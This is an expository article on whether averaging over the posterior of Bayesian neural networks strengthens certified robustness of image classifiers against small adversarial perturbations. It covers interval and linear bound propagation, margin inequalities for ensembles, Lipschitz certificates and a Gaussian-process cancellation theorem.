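# Posterior averaging and the certified robustness of Bayesian neural networks

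## Bayesian neural networks, point estimates and robustness certificates

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. To classify an image, it averages the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. An ordinary network, also called a point-estimate or deterministic network, has one weight setting and produces one output. Both kinds can misclassify inputs that differ only slightly from inputs they classify correctly. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, for a given input, that no small change can alter the prediction. A practical question is whether averaging over weights makes such proofs stronger or more reliable.

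### Small perturbations

Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change δ that makes the classifier label x + δ wrongly. Most work on BNNs measures the size of δ by the largest change to any single pixel, written ‖δ‖∞. Under this measure, the images within distance ε of x, called the ε-ball around x, form a box, because each pixel can change by at most ε independently of the others. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 0.1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers use values such as 1/255 or 8/255.

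Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier ε-robust at x if it gives every point in the ε-ball around x the same class as x. That class need not be correct, so a network that labels a picture of a cat "truck" throughout the ball is ε-robust there. The usual measure is therefore robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which the network is both correct and ε-robust.

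### From one weight setting to an average

A network with weights w turns an input x into a vector of scores f(x, w), one per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinary training searches for a single w that fits the training data D, usually with a penalty on large weights. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

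p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the weights w explain the training labels, and combining it with the prior gives the posterior p(w | D). *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) points out that ordinary training with a squared penalty on the weights finds a peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. A point-estimate network therefore keeps only the weights at one peak and discards the rest of the posterior.

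A BNN predicts with the mean over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = E[softmax f(x, w)], with w drawn from p(w | D)

This expectation has no closed form for neural networks. In practice one draws N weight settings w₁, …, w_N, computes

Ê_N(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ softmax f(x, wᵢ)

and predicts the class with the largest entry. The average runs over output probabilities. Averaging the weights themselves would only give another point-estimate network.

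The type of guarantee also depends on whether the N samples stay the same. If the operator draws them once and keeps them, the predictor is a fixed function, and a proof about it can hold with certainty. If every prediction uses fresh samples, the output is random, and a guarantee needs an extra statistical argument, as Wicker, Chen and colleagues note in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

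### How close the approximations come

Nobody can compute the posterior of a modern network exactly, because it is a distribution over all the network's weights, often millions, and has many separate peaks. Every trained BNN therefore uses an approximation, and a result about "Bayesian" networks may actually be about one particular approximation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the posterior landscape and records its position at intervals. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, and with unlimited running time its samples come from the true posterior. However, it can take an extreme amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised chips, and their CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.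 For small networks, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that sampling takes only 25% more computation than training an ensemble.

Variational inference (VI) picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until the member is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual choice is a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent, an approach called mean-field VI. It needs about twice as many parameters as an ordinary network because each weight has a mean and a spread. The Gaussian cannot represent several peaks or correlations between weights, however long the training lasts.

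Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) obtains a distribution over weights with little computation beyond ordinary training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fitted a Gaussian to the successive weight settings that gradient descent visits, including some of the correlations between weights. They found that this Gaussian approximates the shape of the true posterior, though it describes only the region around one solution.

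Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. It randomly switches off units of a trained network at prediction time and averages the outputs of several passes. Its proponents interpret this as a form of VI. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model itself, and that its predictive distribution assigns zero probability to the true model on test problems with a known answer. Of the methods discussed here, it is the hardest to justify as an approximation to the posterior.

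A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several ordinary networks trained separately from different random starts. Each member sits near a peak of the posterior, and the ensemble ignores the spread around each peak. Many researchers regard it as a non-Bayesian method, yet Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions are closer to HMC's than those of mean-field VI are. On CIFAR-10, they measured how often each method's top class agrees with HMC's and how far its predicted probabilities are from HMC's (total variation, where 0 means identical). For HMC itself, they compared one run with two others. The last column gives accuracy on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

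| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

HMC ranks first on clean images and last on corrupted ones, so a model closer to the true posterior is not necessarily more stable when its input changes. The corruptions are random, not adversarial, so these results don't establish anything about robustness certificates.

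### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference test for robustness. Starting from a point in the ε-ball, each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss L, then projects the result back into the ball:

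x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇ₓL(w, x_t, y) )

Here Π is the projection. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the network is not robust at x, but PGD can miss such points because it follows gradients. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images and reached much the same loss each time, which is good evidence that gradient methods would not find much worse points. They acknowledge that isolated worse points may still exist.

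An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight for which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, found no misclassified version in the ball of radius ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a two.

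A certificate errs in the other direction. It is a proof that no point of the ball changes the prediction, and certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. So at any given ε:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The first gap arises because exact proofs are expensive. Deciding ε-robustness exactly is NP-complete for ordinary networks with ReLU units (units that replace negative values by zero), so the time needed can explode as networks grow. Practical methods simplify the problem. They never certify a network wrongly, but they may return "unknown" at an input where the network is in fact robust. (Randomized smoothing, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, yields certificates that hold with high probability instead of certainty.)

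A network can have lower error under attack than another and still lack a useful guarantee, as two MNIST networks that Gowal and colleagues compared at ε = 0.1 show. The first was trained on PGD examples and had an error under attack of only 1.34%, but their solver could not establish a useful bound on its worst-case error within the time limit. The second was trained for provability. Its error under attack was higher, at 2.11%, but the solver proved that no attack within ε could raise it above 2.23%.

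### Interval bound propagation

The simplest proof method in this field is interval bound propagation (IBP). It pushes the whole box of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a box that contains every possible output. For a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, let the centre be μ = (u + l)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b maps them to

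μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The signs drop out because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the output further. The new box runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so one applies it to the two ends directly.

Take a network with two inputs and a layer of two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

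Suppose the correct class has the score h₁ + 0.2 and its only rival has the score h₂. At the input (0.6, 0.4), the neurons output 0.2 and 0.1, so the margin, the correct score minus the rival score, is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Let each coordinate of the input change by up to ε = 0.1. The centre before ReLU is (0.2, 0.1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The intervals are [0, 0.4] and [−0.1, 0.3], and ReLU turns the second into [0, 0.3]. The smallest margin over these intervals is 0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is negative, so IBP fails to certify the input.

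Yet the network is robust there. h₁ reaches 0 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ reaches 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.7, so no single input does both. The true smallest margin in the box is 0.1. IBP misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. In this example it certifies only radii below 0.075, although the prediction is safe for every radius below 0.15.

Linear bound propagation (LBP) recovers some of the tightness that IBP loses. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves the dependence between neurons. Here h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ everywhere in the box, and h₂ is at most 0.75 · (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8). Substituting both gives a margin of at least 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.8, whose minimum over the box is 0.05. Because this minimum is positive, LBP certifies the network at the same input where IBP could not. LBP requires more computation per layer than IBP.

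The slack also depends on training. Gowal and colleagues included the IBP bound in the training loss, which produced networks for which IBP was almost as tight as a far slower solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the upper bound on worst-case error was 68.44% with IBP and 67.96% with the solver. A rise in certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network has become more robust, or only that its bounds have become tighter.

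### Two definitions of robustness for a distribution over networks

With a posterior in place of a single w, "the network is robust at x" can mean two things. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define both for a set T of inputs, such as an ε-ball, and a set S of acceptable outputs. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that is robust on its own:

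P_safe(T, S) = Prob( f(x, w) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ), with w drawn from p(w | D)

A BNN is decision robust if its single prediction ŷ(x) is in S for all x ∈ T. In classification, ŷ(x) is the class with the largest entry in E[softmax f(x, w)], so the averaged prediction must keep the correct class throughout the ball.

Neither property implies the other. With three equally likely networks and two classes, suppose each network fails at a different corner of the ball, giving the correct class 0.4 there while the other two give it 0.9. P_safe is then zero, but the average at those corners is about 0.73, so the decision can still be robust. Conversely, if two networks give the correct class 0.55 everywhere in the ball and the third drops to 0.1 at one point, P_safe is two thirds, but the average at that point is 0.4 and the decision flips.

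Probabilistic and decision robustness coincide for a point-estimate network, because P_safe can only be 0 or 1. The BNN counterpart of an ordinary network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the BNN is correct and has a proof of decision robustness. Averaging P_safe over a test set instead gives the expected robust accuracy of one network drawn at random from the posterior, but someone who deploys the posterior average is not using a single drawn network. Elsewhere, "probabilistic robustness" can mean robustness to random perturbations with the weights fixed; *PRBench* (2025) benchmarks this property.

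### Why people expected Bayesian networks to be safer

The hope rests on uncertainty. Networks drawn from a posterior all fit the training data, so they agree near it. Far from the data nothing forces them to agree, and their average drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes. Smith and Gal start from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, the thin region of image space that real pictures occupy. If so, an adversarial image should look uncertain to a BNN, and the system could refuse to classify it. They measure this disagreement by the mutual information between the label and the weights:

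I = H( E[p] ) − E[ H(p) ]

Here p is the softmax output of one sampled network, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out probabilities are. The quantity is high when each sampled network predicts confidently but their predictions differ.

Gal and Smith (2018) turned the intuition into a theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. Their idealised BNN fits every training point perfectly, and its predictions don't change under any transformation that preserves the true label. Because its output varies continuously, its confident prediction at each training point also holds within some ball around that point. Outside all these balls it is uncertain by definition, so it makes no confident errors.

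The result depends largely on how the network is defined, and Gal and Smith state that they did not prove such a network exists. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the balls, and it counts only confident errors as adversarial. If the probability of the correct class falls from 55% to 45% inside the ε-ball, the change is harmless by this standard because the system can abstain, but it rules out a robustness certificate. Good uncertainty estimates may therefore help to flag bad inputs without making the predicted class more stable.

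Flagging inputs by their uncertainty can also fail. An attacker who pushes the averaged prediction towards confidence in a wrong class also lowers its entropy, and mutual information can never exceed that entropy. Smith and Gal found regions far from the training data where dropout networks were confident. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes an attack that takes the random dropout samples into account and evades a detector based on their disagreement.

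Claims that a BNN is "more robust" can therefore mean three things. The averaged model may have higher robust accuracy, which usually takes too much computation to calculate. Researchers may be able to prove more of its robustness, which depends on the proof method as well as the model. In the weakest sense, the model may withstand known attacks. In Wicker and colleagues' 2021 experiments on MNIST at ε = 0.1, a BNN trained with HMC in the standard way withstood PGD well, but IBP and LBP certified none of the test images, so the results barely narrow down its true robust accuracy.

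## What averaging does to a robustness guarantee

Posterior averaging protects a prediction when the sampled networks are vulnerable to different perturbations, but it cannot help much when one perturbation harms all of them. An inequality about margins covers both cases and explains why some certificates don't account for this protection.

### The margin of an average

Call the networks drawn from the posterior the members of the average, and suppose for now that there are only two classes. The margin mᵢ(x) of member i is the probability it gives to the correct class minus the probability it gives to the rival. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the member is right. A BNN averages probabilities, so its margin is the mean of its members' margins. For the ε-ball B around an input,

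min over B of (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ(x′) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ [ min over B of mᵢ(x′) ]

The left side is the averaged model's worst margin over the ball, and the model is robust if this margin is positive. The right side is the mean of the members' own worst margins. At every point of the ball, each member's margin is at least its own minimum, so the mean of the margins is at least the mean of the minima. This holds at the point where the mean margin is lowest, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal exactly when a single point of the ball minimizes every member's margin.

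Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations, a and b, and there are two members:

| | Margin at a | Margin at b | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Member 2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The attacker can fool either member alone but not the average. Averaging the members' separate worst cases gives −0.1, which is not enough to prove that the average is robust.

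These numbers also arise in a continuous setting. If one pixel changes by δ, with δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the two members' margins are 0.2 + 3δ and 0.2 − 3δ, the changes cancel and the average margin stays at 0.2. With many pixels, each margin near the input is approximately cᵢ + gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ lists the member's sensitivity to each pixel. The worst case for one member is then cᵢ − ε‖gᵢ‖₁, where ‖gᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sensitivities. The worst case for the average is c̄ − ε‖ḡ‖₁, where c̄ and ḡ are the means over members. This is better than the mean of the members' worst cases whenever two members have sensitivities of opposite sign to at least one pixel.

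*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a stricter condition for a good ensemble, that no direction lowers every member's confidence at once. By the inequality, averaging can help even when an ensemble is far from meeting that condition.

### Shared weaknesses

Now suppose three members have margins of +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9 at the same perturbation, and these are their worst margins in the ball. The average there is −0.1, so the decision fails even though two thirds of the posterior is robust, because the negative margin is larger in magnitude than the two positive margins combined.

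When an ensemble averages probabilities, a single member among N can lower the average margin by at most 2/N, which happens when its own margin drops from +1 to −1. Many ensembles instead average logits, the raw scores before softmax, which have no such limit. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) point out in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* that scaling up a network's logits by a constant leaves its own robustness unchanged but increases its margin and its influence on the average. They rescale the members before combining them. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) also average logits in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. The inequality holds for both kinds of average, but a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other.

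If every member predicts the correct class throughout the ball, so does the average. At each point, every member gives the correct class a higher score than any other class, and averaging preserves these inequalities. This holds for any number of classes. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, prove a partial converse. If the average is robust, no perturbation in the ball makes all members predict the same wrong class. However, the average can be robust even when no member is, as the example with a and b shows.

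At any single input, the average fails only if some member fails. Over a whole test set, it can still do worse than its worst member, because different members can make it fail at different inputs. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, construct such a case with two linear classifiers and two inputs. Each classifier is robustly right about a different input and very confidently wrong about the other. Their construction averages raw scores, but averaging softmax probabilities gives the same result. The correct class gets probability 0.88 from one classifier and 0.002 from the other, which averages to 0.44. If the inputs are equally common, each classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the average has 0%.

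Dbouk and Shanbhag mainly study a different system, which draws one member at random for each prediction. They prove that its error under the worst attack never exceeds that of its worst member. For two members with equal error, drawing at random helps only if there are inputs where an attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation. The pair in the table meets this condition, but a random draw would be wrong half the time at a, while the average is always right.

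Real networks seem to have such complementary weaknesses only to a limited extent. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five networks separately on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Each had an accuracy of about 42% under attack at ε = 8/255. Choosing among them at random raised this to 45.8%, still far below the clean accuracy of 74%. They note that perturbations tend to transfer, meaning that one that fools a network often fools others trained for the same task. These networks had different random initializations, and samples from around one peak of a posterior are likely to be even more alike.

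### A certificate from one bound per network

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues gave the basic certificate for an averaged prediction. It uses IBP on one sampled network at a time:

1. Propagate the ε-ball through member i to get a lowest and a highest value for each logit.
2. Compute softmax with the correct class at its lowest logit and all other classes at their highest. The result ℓᵢ is a lower bound on the probability of the correct class, because softmax rises with a class's own logit and falls with the others.
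3. For each rival c, set c to its highest logit and all other classes to their lowest. This yields an upper bound uᵢ,c on the rival's probability.
4. Average these bounds over the members to get ℓ̄ and ū_c.

By their Theorem 1, the averaged prediction is the correct class throughout the ball if ℓ̄ > ū_c for every rival c. At every point of the ball, the average probability of the correct class is at least ℓ̄ and that of each rival is at most ū_c, so the correct class always has the highest average probability. The BNN's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass this check, which requires N runs of IBP per input.

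With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the upper bound for the other class is 1 − ℓᵢ, and the certified margin is the mean of 2ℓᵢ − 1. A mean never exceeds its largest term, so the certified margin of the average is at most that of the best member at that input, and so is its certified radius. Whenever this method certifies the average in a two-class problem, it could have certified at least one member alone.

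Averaging can still certify an input that most members can't certify individually. Lower bounds of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 have a mean of 0.6, which is enough for a certificate, although only the first member has one. But in the example with a and b, even the exact lower bounds are 0.45 for both members, so the certificate fails. Replacing IBP with a tighter method wouldn't help, because the averaging procedure takes each member's minimum before it averages.

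Capturing the cancellation requires combining the members before minimising. Zhang and colleagues add up the members' linear bounds and then take the worst case over the ball, so opposite sensitivities cancel as in the formula with ḡ. Jonas and Evans treat the whole ensemble as one large network whose last layer computes the mean, and give that network to an ordinary verifier. With two small MNIST networks, they certified more images for the average than for either network alone at every perturbation size they tested. Both approaches rely on averaging being a linear operation on the logits. A BNN applies softmax before it averages, so a joint proof must also bound that nonlinear step.

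### How the average can still certify more

Averaging per-member bounds can raise certified accuracy in two ways, despite the limit for two classes. One arises when the best member differs between inputs. Suppose two members have lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.45 on one image, and 0.45 and 0.9 on another. Each member certifies one image. The average certifies both, with a bound of 0.675 on each. This reverses Dbouk and Shanbhag's construction. The outcome depends on whether the failing member is slightly or confidently wrong.

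Jonas and Evans produced this kind of diversity on purpose. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, they trained some networks to be robust only on images of certain digits and averaged them. All the certified figures come from joint proofs:

| Model | Certified accuracy | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One network robust on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two networks, even and odd digits | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Two networks, digits grouped by similarity | 78.1% | 3.0% |
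| Five networks, two digits each | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten networks, one digit each | 85.6% | 1.5% |

The specialist for even digits certified only 38.0% of all test images alone, so the gain comes from combining the members. However, Bayesian inference does not assign different digits to different samples. Posterior samples all fit the same data under the same objective, so these results are better read as showing what averaging can do with ideal members.

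The other way needs three or more classes, so that members can fail against different rival classes, even at the same point. For example, one member might give probabilities of 0.4 to the correct class, 0.5 to rival B and 0.1 to rival C, while another gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both members misclassify the point, but their average of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.1. The certificate of Wicker and colleagues can capture this gain because it averages the bounds for each rival separately before comparing them. It can therefore certify an input for which no member has a certificate.

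Zhang and colleagues overlooked such cases when they chose ensemble weights. They removed every training image that no member certified, reasoning that no ensemble could certify it either. The example with rivals B and C and the one with opposite sensitivities both contradict this, so their procedure may have ignored images on which averaging would have helped most.

Jonas and Evans also tested a pair of networks in which one resisted changes towards odd digits and the other towards even digits. The odd-target network alone certified 21.1% of test images. The average of the two certified 35.6%, which is still only about half of what the single all-round network achieved.

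The differences are smaller with less artificial members. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks of the same design, each on a different random 80% of the pixels, and compared their verified error, the share of test images without a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the members were about equally good, with verified errors from 54.73% to 55.11%. Their plain average had an error of 53.61%, about one percentage point better than the best member. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, some members were much weaker than others, with errors from 42.98% to 51.62%, and the average had an error of 43.94%, about one point worse than the best member. These figures come from joint bounds, which can capture cancellation in the average that separate bounds miss.

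### Lipschitz bounds

Another family of certificates limits how fast a network's output can change. A score function has Lipschitz constant L if no score changes by more than L times the largest pixel change. Within distance ε, the correct score can then fall by at most Lε and a rival's can rise by at most Lε. A prediction with margin M is therefore safe for every ε below

M / (2L)

This is the ℓ∞ case of a theorem that Brau and colleagues state for general norms. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses the Euclidean version, with √2 in place of 2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) adds that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the margin and L alone.

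For an average, Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most the average of the members' constants. The argument is the triangle inequality: the change in a mean is at most the mean of the changes. With two classes, the averaged model therefore has a certified radius of

Σᵢ mᵢ(x) / (2 Σᵢ Lᵢ)

This radius is again never larger than the best member's. If R is the largest of the members' radii, then mᵢ ≤ 2R·Lᵢ for every member, whether its margin is positive or negative, and summing over the members gives the same bound for the average. For example, two members with margins 0.6 and 0.4 and constants 2 and 1 have radii of 0.15 and 0.20, and their average has a radius of about 0.17.

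The true constant of the average can be much smaller than this bound. For example, the margins 0.2 + 3δ and 0.2 − 3δ each have a slope of size 3, so the bound for their average is also 3, but their average stays at 0.2 for every δ. Tholeti and Kalyani conclude that the most robust weighting puts all weight on the member with the lowest constant, which is right only if the members' slopes don't cancel in this way.

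Their own measurements suggest that it was nearly absent in their networks. For three fully connected MNIST networks of different depths, they estimated local constants of 24.23, 18.59 and 12.45, with a mean of 18.42. The equally weighted average of the networks had an estimated constant of 18.28. For three convolutional networks, the mean was 6.87 and the estimate for the average was 6.40. These estimates come from searching near test images, so they are not proofs, but like Dbouk and Shanbhag's results, they indicate that networks trained on the same data mostly share their sensitive directions.

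### What the certificate covers

A certificate for "the BNN" can refer to three different predictors.

Theorem 1 of Wicker and colleagues applies with certainty to a fixed set of N sampled networks that the operator stores and reuses for every prediction. The quality of the posterior approximation doesn't affect the proof, which concerns only the stored networks.

**Samples redrawn at each prediction.** Here an unlucky draw can fail at an input where most draws succeed. Wicker and colleagues point to concentration inequalities such as Chernoff's bound, which limit how far a sample mean strays from its expected value. For two classes, let μ be the expected value of the lower bound ℓ over the posterior. If μ is above ½, Hoeffding's inequality, a bound of this kind, gives

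Prob( mean of N new lower bounds ≤ ½ ) ≤ exp( −2N (μ − ½)² )

Suppose 1,000 independent draws have a mean lower bound of 0.75. Then, with 99.9% confidence, μ is at least 0.69, and a fresh set of 100 networks has at most about a 0.07% chance of failing somewhere in the ball. Since each ℓ covers the whole ball, this holds even if the attacker sees the draw before choosing a perturbation. But the limit applies to each prediction separately. If an attacker can try a thousand times, with a new draw each time, the inequality no longer guarantees that success is unlikely. It also assumes independent samples, so it applies to draws from a Gaussian fitted by VI but not to successive HMC samples.

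**The exact average over the posterior** is the expectation E[softmax f(x, w)], with no sampling error. It is exact for the approximate posterior that the operator has, such as a Gaussian fitted by VI. Sampling can still support a statistical certificate. In the same example, μ ≥ 0.69 is enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the exact average is robust. A guarantee with no chance of error requires bounding the network over whole regions of weights. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) lists work of both kinds for BNNs, with statistical confidence bounds from 2019 and certified bounds on probabilistic robustness from 2020.

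A proof for one of these predictors may not hold for the others. A stored set of ten networks may be robust at an input where the exact average is not, because the ten samples happened to be good ones.

### What to compare the average with

A claim that averaging improves robustness also needs a baseline, and each choice of baseline answers a different question.

Comparing a BNN with a separately trained network shows whether someone who wants certificates should use a BNN at all, but it mixes the effect of averaging with differences in training and size. Averaging ten networks takes ten times the computation of running one, so a fair comparison may be with a larger single network. The evidence is divided on whether averaging does better than a larger network. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe that larger adversarially trained networks can match a leading type of ensemble in accuracy under attack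 with the same amount of computation. For certificates, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging eleven small networks with a combined size of 10 megabytes gave a lower verified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 than an earlier single network of 40 megabytes (74.50% against 78.22%).

The network at the posterior mean averages the weights instead of the outputs. It comes from the same training as the BNN, so comparing the two separates the benefit of averaging predictions from the benefit of Bayesian training. If the posterior is so narrow that the outputs are almost linear in the weights over that range, the two predictors nearly coincide and averaging can add little. The posterior-mean network is a suitable baseline for a Gaussian posterior, which has one peak. When HMC samples come from separate peaks, their mean may lie between the peaks and make a poor network.

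Comparing a BNN with a single posterior sample tests the inequality most directly, because the two differ only in the number of networks. The sample's expected certified accuracy is the mean over the members, and the averaged model can beat that mean while losing to the best member. Horváth and colleagues therefore compare their ensembles with the best member, which is a harder test. For a BNN, that comparison requires certifying many samples and choosing the best on held-out data, but afterwards the operator needs to run only one network.

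## A theorem for infinitely wide Bayesian networks

If the members' sensitivities to every pixel cancelled completely, a small perturbation would barely move the averaged prediction. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that this cancellation happens in a BNN in an idealised limit. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved a version of the claim in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, and the final journal version followed in 2025. Their result is the strongest theoretical case for averaging, because it applies even if every member is vulnerable on its own.

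### An earlier argument from uncertainty

Gal and Smith's 2018 theorem on idealised BNNs relies on uncertainty instead of cancellation. They illustrate its invariance condition with two concentric spheres, one per class. A BNN with built-in rotation invariance needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both. Without the invariance, it would still make no confident errors, but it would be uncertain almost everywhere on the spheres. How quickly uncertainty rises away from the training data depends on the architecture, and in some models it rises too slowly or not at all.

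Gal and Smith tested the idea with HMC on synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They used a gradient attack with momentum and drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient. At ε = 0.1 the attack changed the label in 14% of cases for the HMC network and 52% for an ordinary one. Random noise of the same size changed it in 10% and 3% of cases, respectively. The attack did only slightly better than noise on the HMC network, so the gradients helped it little. But noise alone changed the label more often for the HMC network than for the ordinary one, and at ε = 0.2 the gap grew to 23% against 3%.

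### Why the gradients might cancel

Carbone and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold M with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Their argument has four steps:

1. A very wide network, trained to convergence on unlimited data, fits the labels perfectly everywhere on M.
2. Its loss is then zero all along M, so the loss gradient has no component along M. Whatever gradient remains must point off the manifold.
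3. The data don't constrain the network off M. For any network that fits M and has off-manifold gradient v at a point x, some other network fits M equally well and has gradient −v there. To construct it, one adds a smooth function that is zero on M and reverses the slope at x. A wide enough network can represent the sum.
4. Both networks have the same likelihood. If the prior favours neither, they have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

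The conclusion is that, for almost every x on M,

E[ ∇ₓ L(x, w) ] = 0, with w drawn from p(w | D)

Gradient attacks then have no direction to follow. These include PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

A pixel that is blank in every training image, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, gives a toy example. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x₂ = 0 throughout the training data. The data determine w₁ but carry no information about w₂. Gradient descent never changes w₂, because its gradient contains the factor x₂, so an ordinary network keeps its random initial value. If that value is 3, an attacker who raises x₂ by 0.1 shifts the score by 0.3. In a Bayesian network, the posterior distribution of w₂ is the same as its prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, +3 and −3 are equally likely, and the averaged score does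 not depend on x₂.

The fourth step has a gap. For every network with slope v there is one with slope −v, but that doesn't show the two kinds have the same total posterior probability. Bortolussi and colleagues make this point themselves and call the cancellation in the 2020 paper a conjecture.

The second step also has a problem. A nonnegative loss that equals zero at x is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero in every direction, even for a single ordinary network. The network's output can still change steeply off M, which makes the network vulnerable. The gradient of the output is therefore more informative than the gradient of the loss, and the later theorems are about the output.

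### A proof through Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues use a known result about width. If all weights have independent Gaussian priors, an infinitely wide BNN becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After training on x₁, …, x_n, the mean prediction has the form

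E[f(x)] = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the coefficients aᵢ don't depend on x. For fully connected networks, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through the products x·x, x·xᵢ and xᵢ·xᵢ.

Now suppose that M is a linear subspace, so it is flat and passes through the origin. Take a point x on M and move it in a direction v at right angles to M. The product x·xᵢ changes at the rate v·xᵢ, and x·x changes at the rate 2v·x. Both rates are zero because xᵢ and x lie in M. So no kernel value changes to first order, and neither does the mean prediction. This holds for any number of training points. A second theorem covers classification, where f is the score before it becomes a probability.

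The same result follows from symmetry. Reflecting the input space through the flat manifold M leaves every training point unchanged. If all first-layer weights of a fully connected network have the same Gaussian prior, each network and its mirror image have equal prior probability and fit the data equally well, so they have equal weight in the exact posterior. Their off-manifold slopes are opposite and cancel in the posterior average. The argument holds at any width and also applies to averages of softmax probabilities, but it requires the flat manifold, the symmetric prior and the exact posterior.

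| Assumption | Carbone and colleagues | Bortolussi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Infinite | Infinite |
| Training data | Unlimited | Any amount for off-manifold directions |
| Prior | Uninformative (uniform or very wide Gaussian) | Independent Gaussians |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact |
| Data manifold | Smooth, may be curved | Linear subspace |
| Cancellation | Conjectured | Proved |

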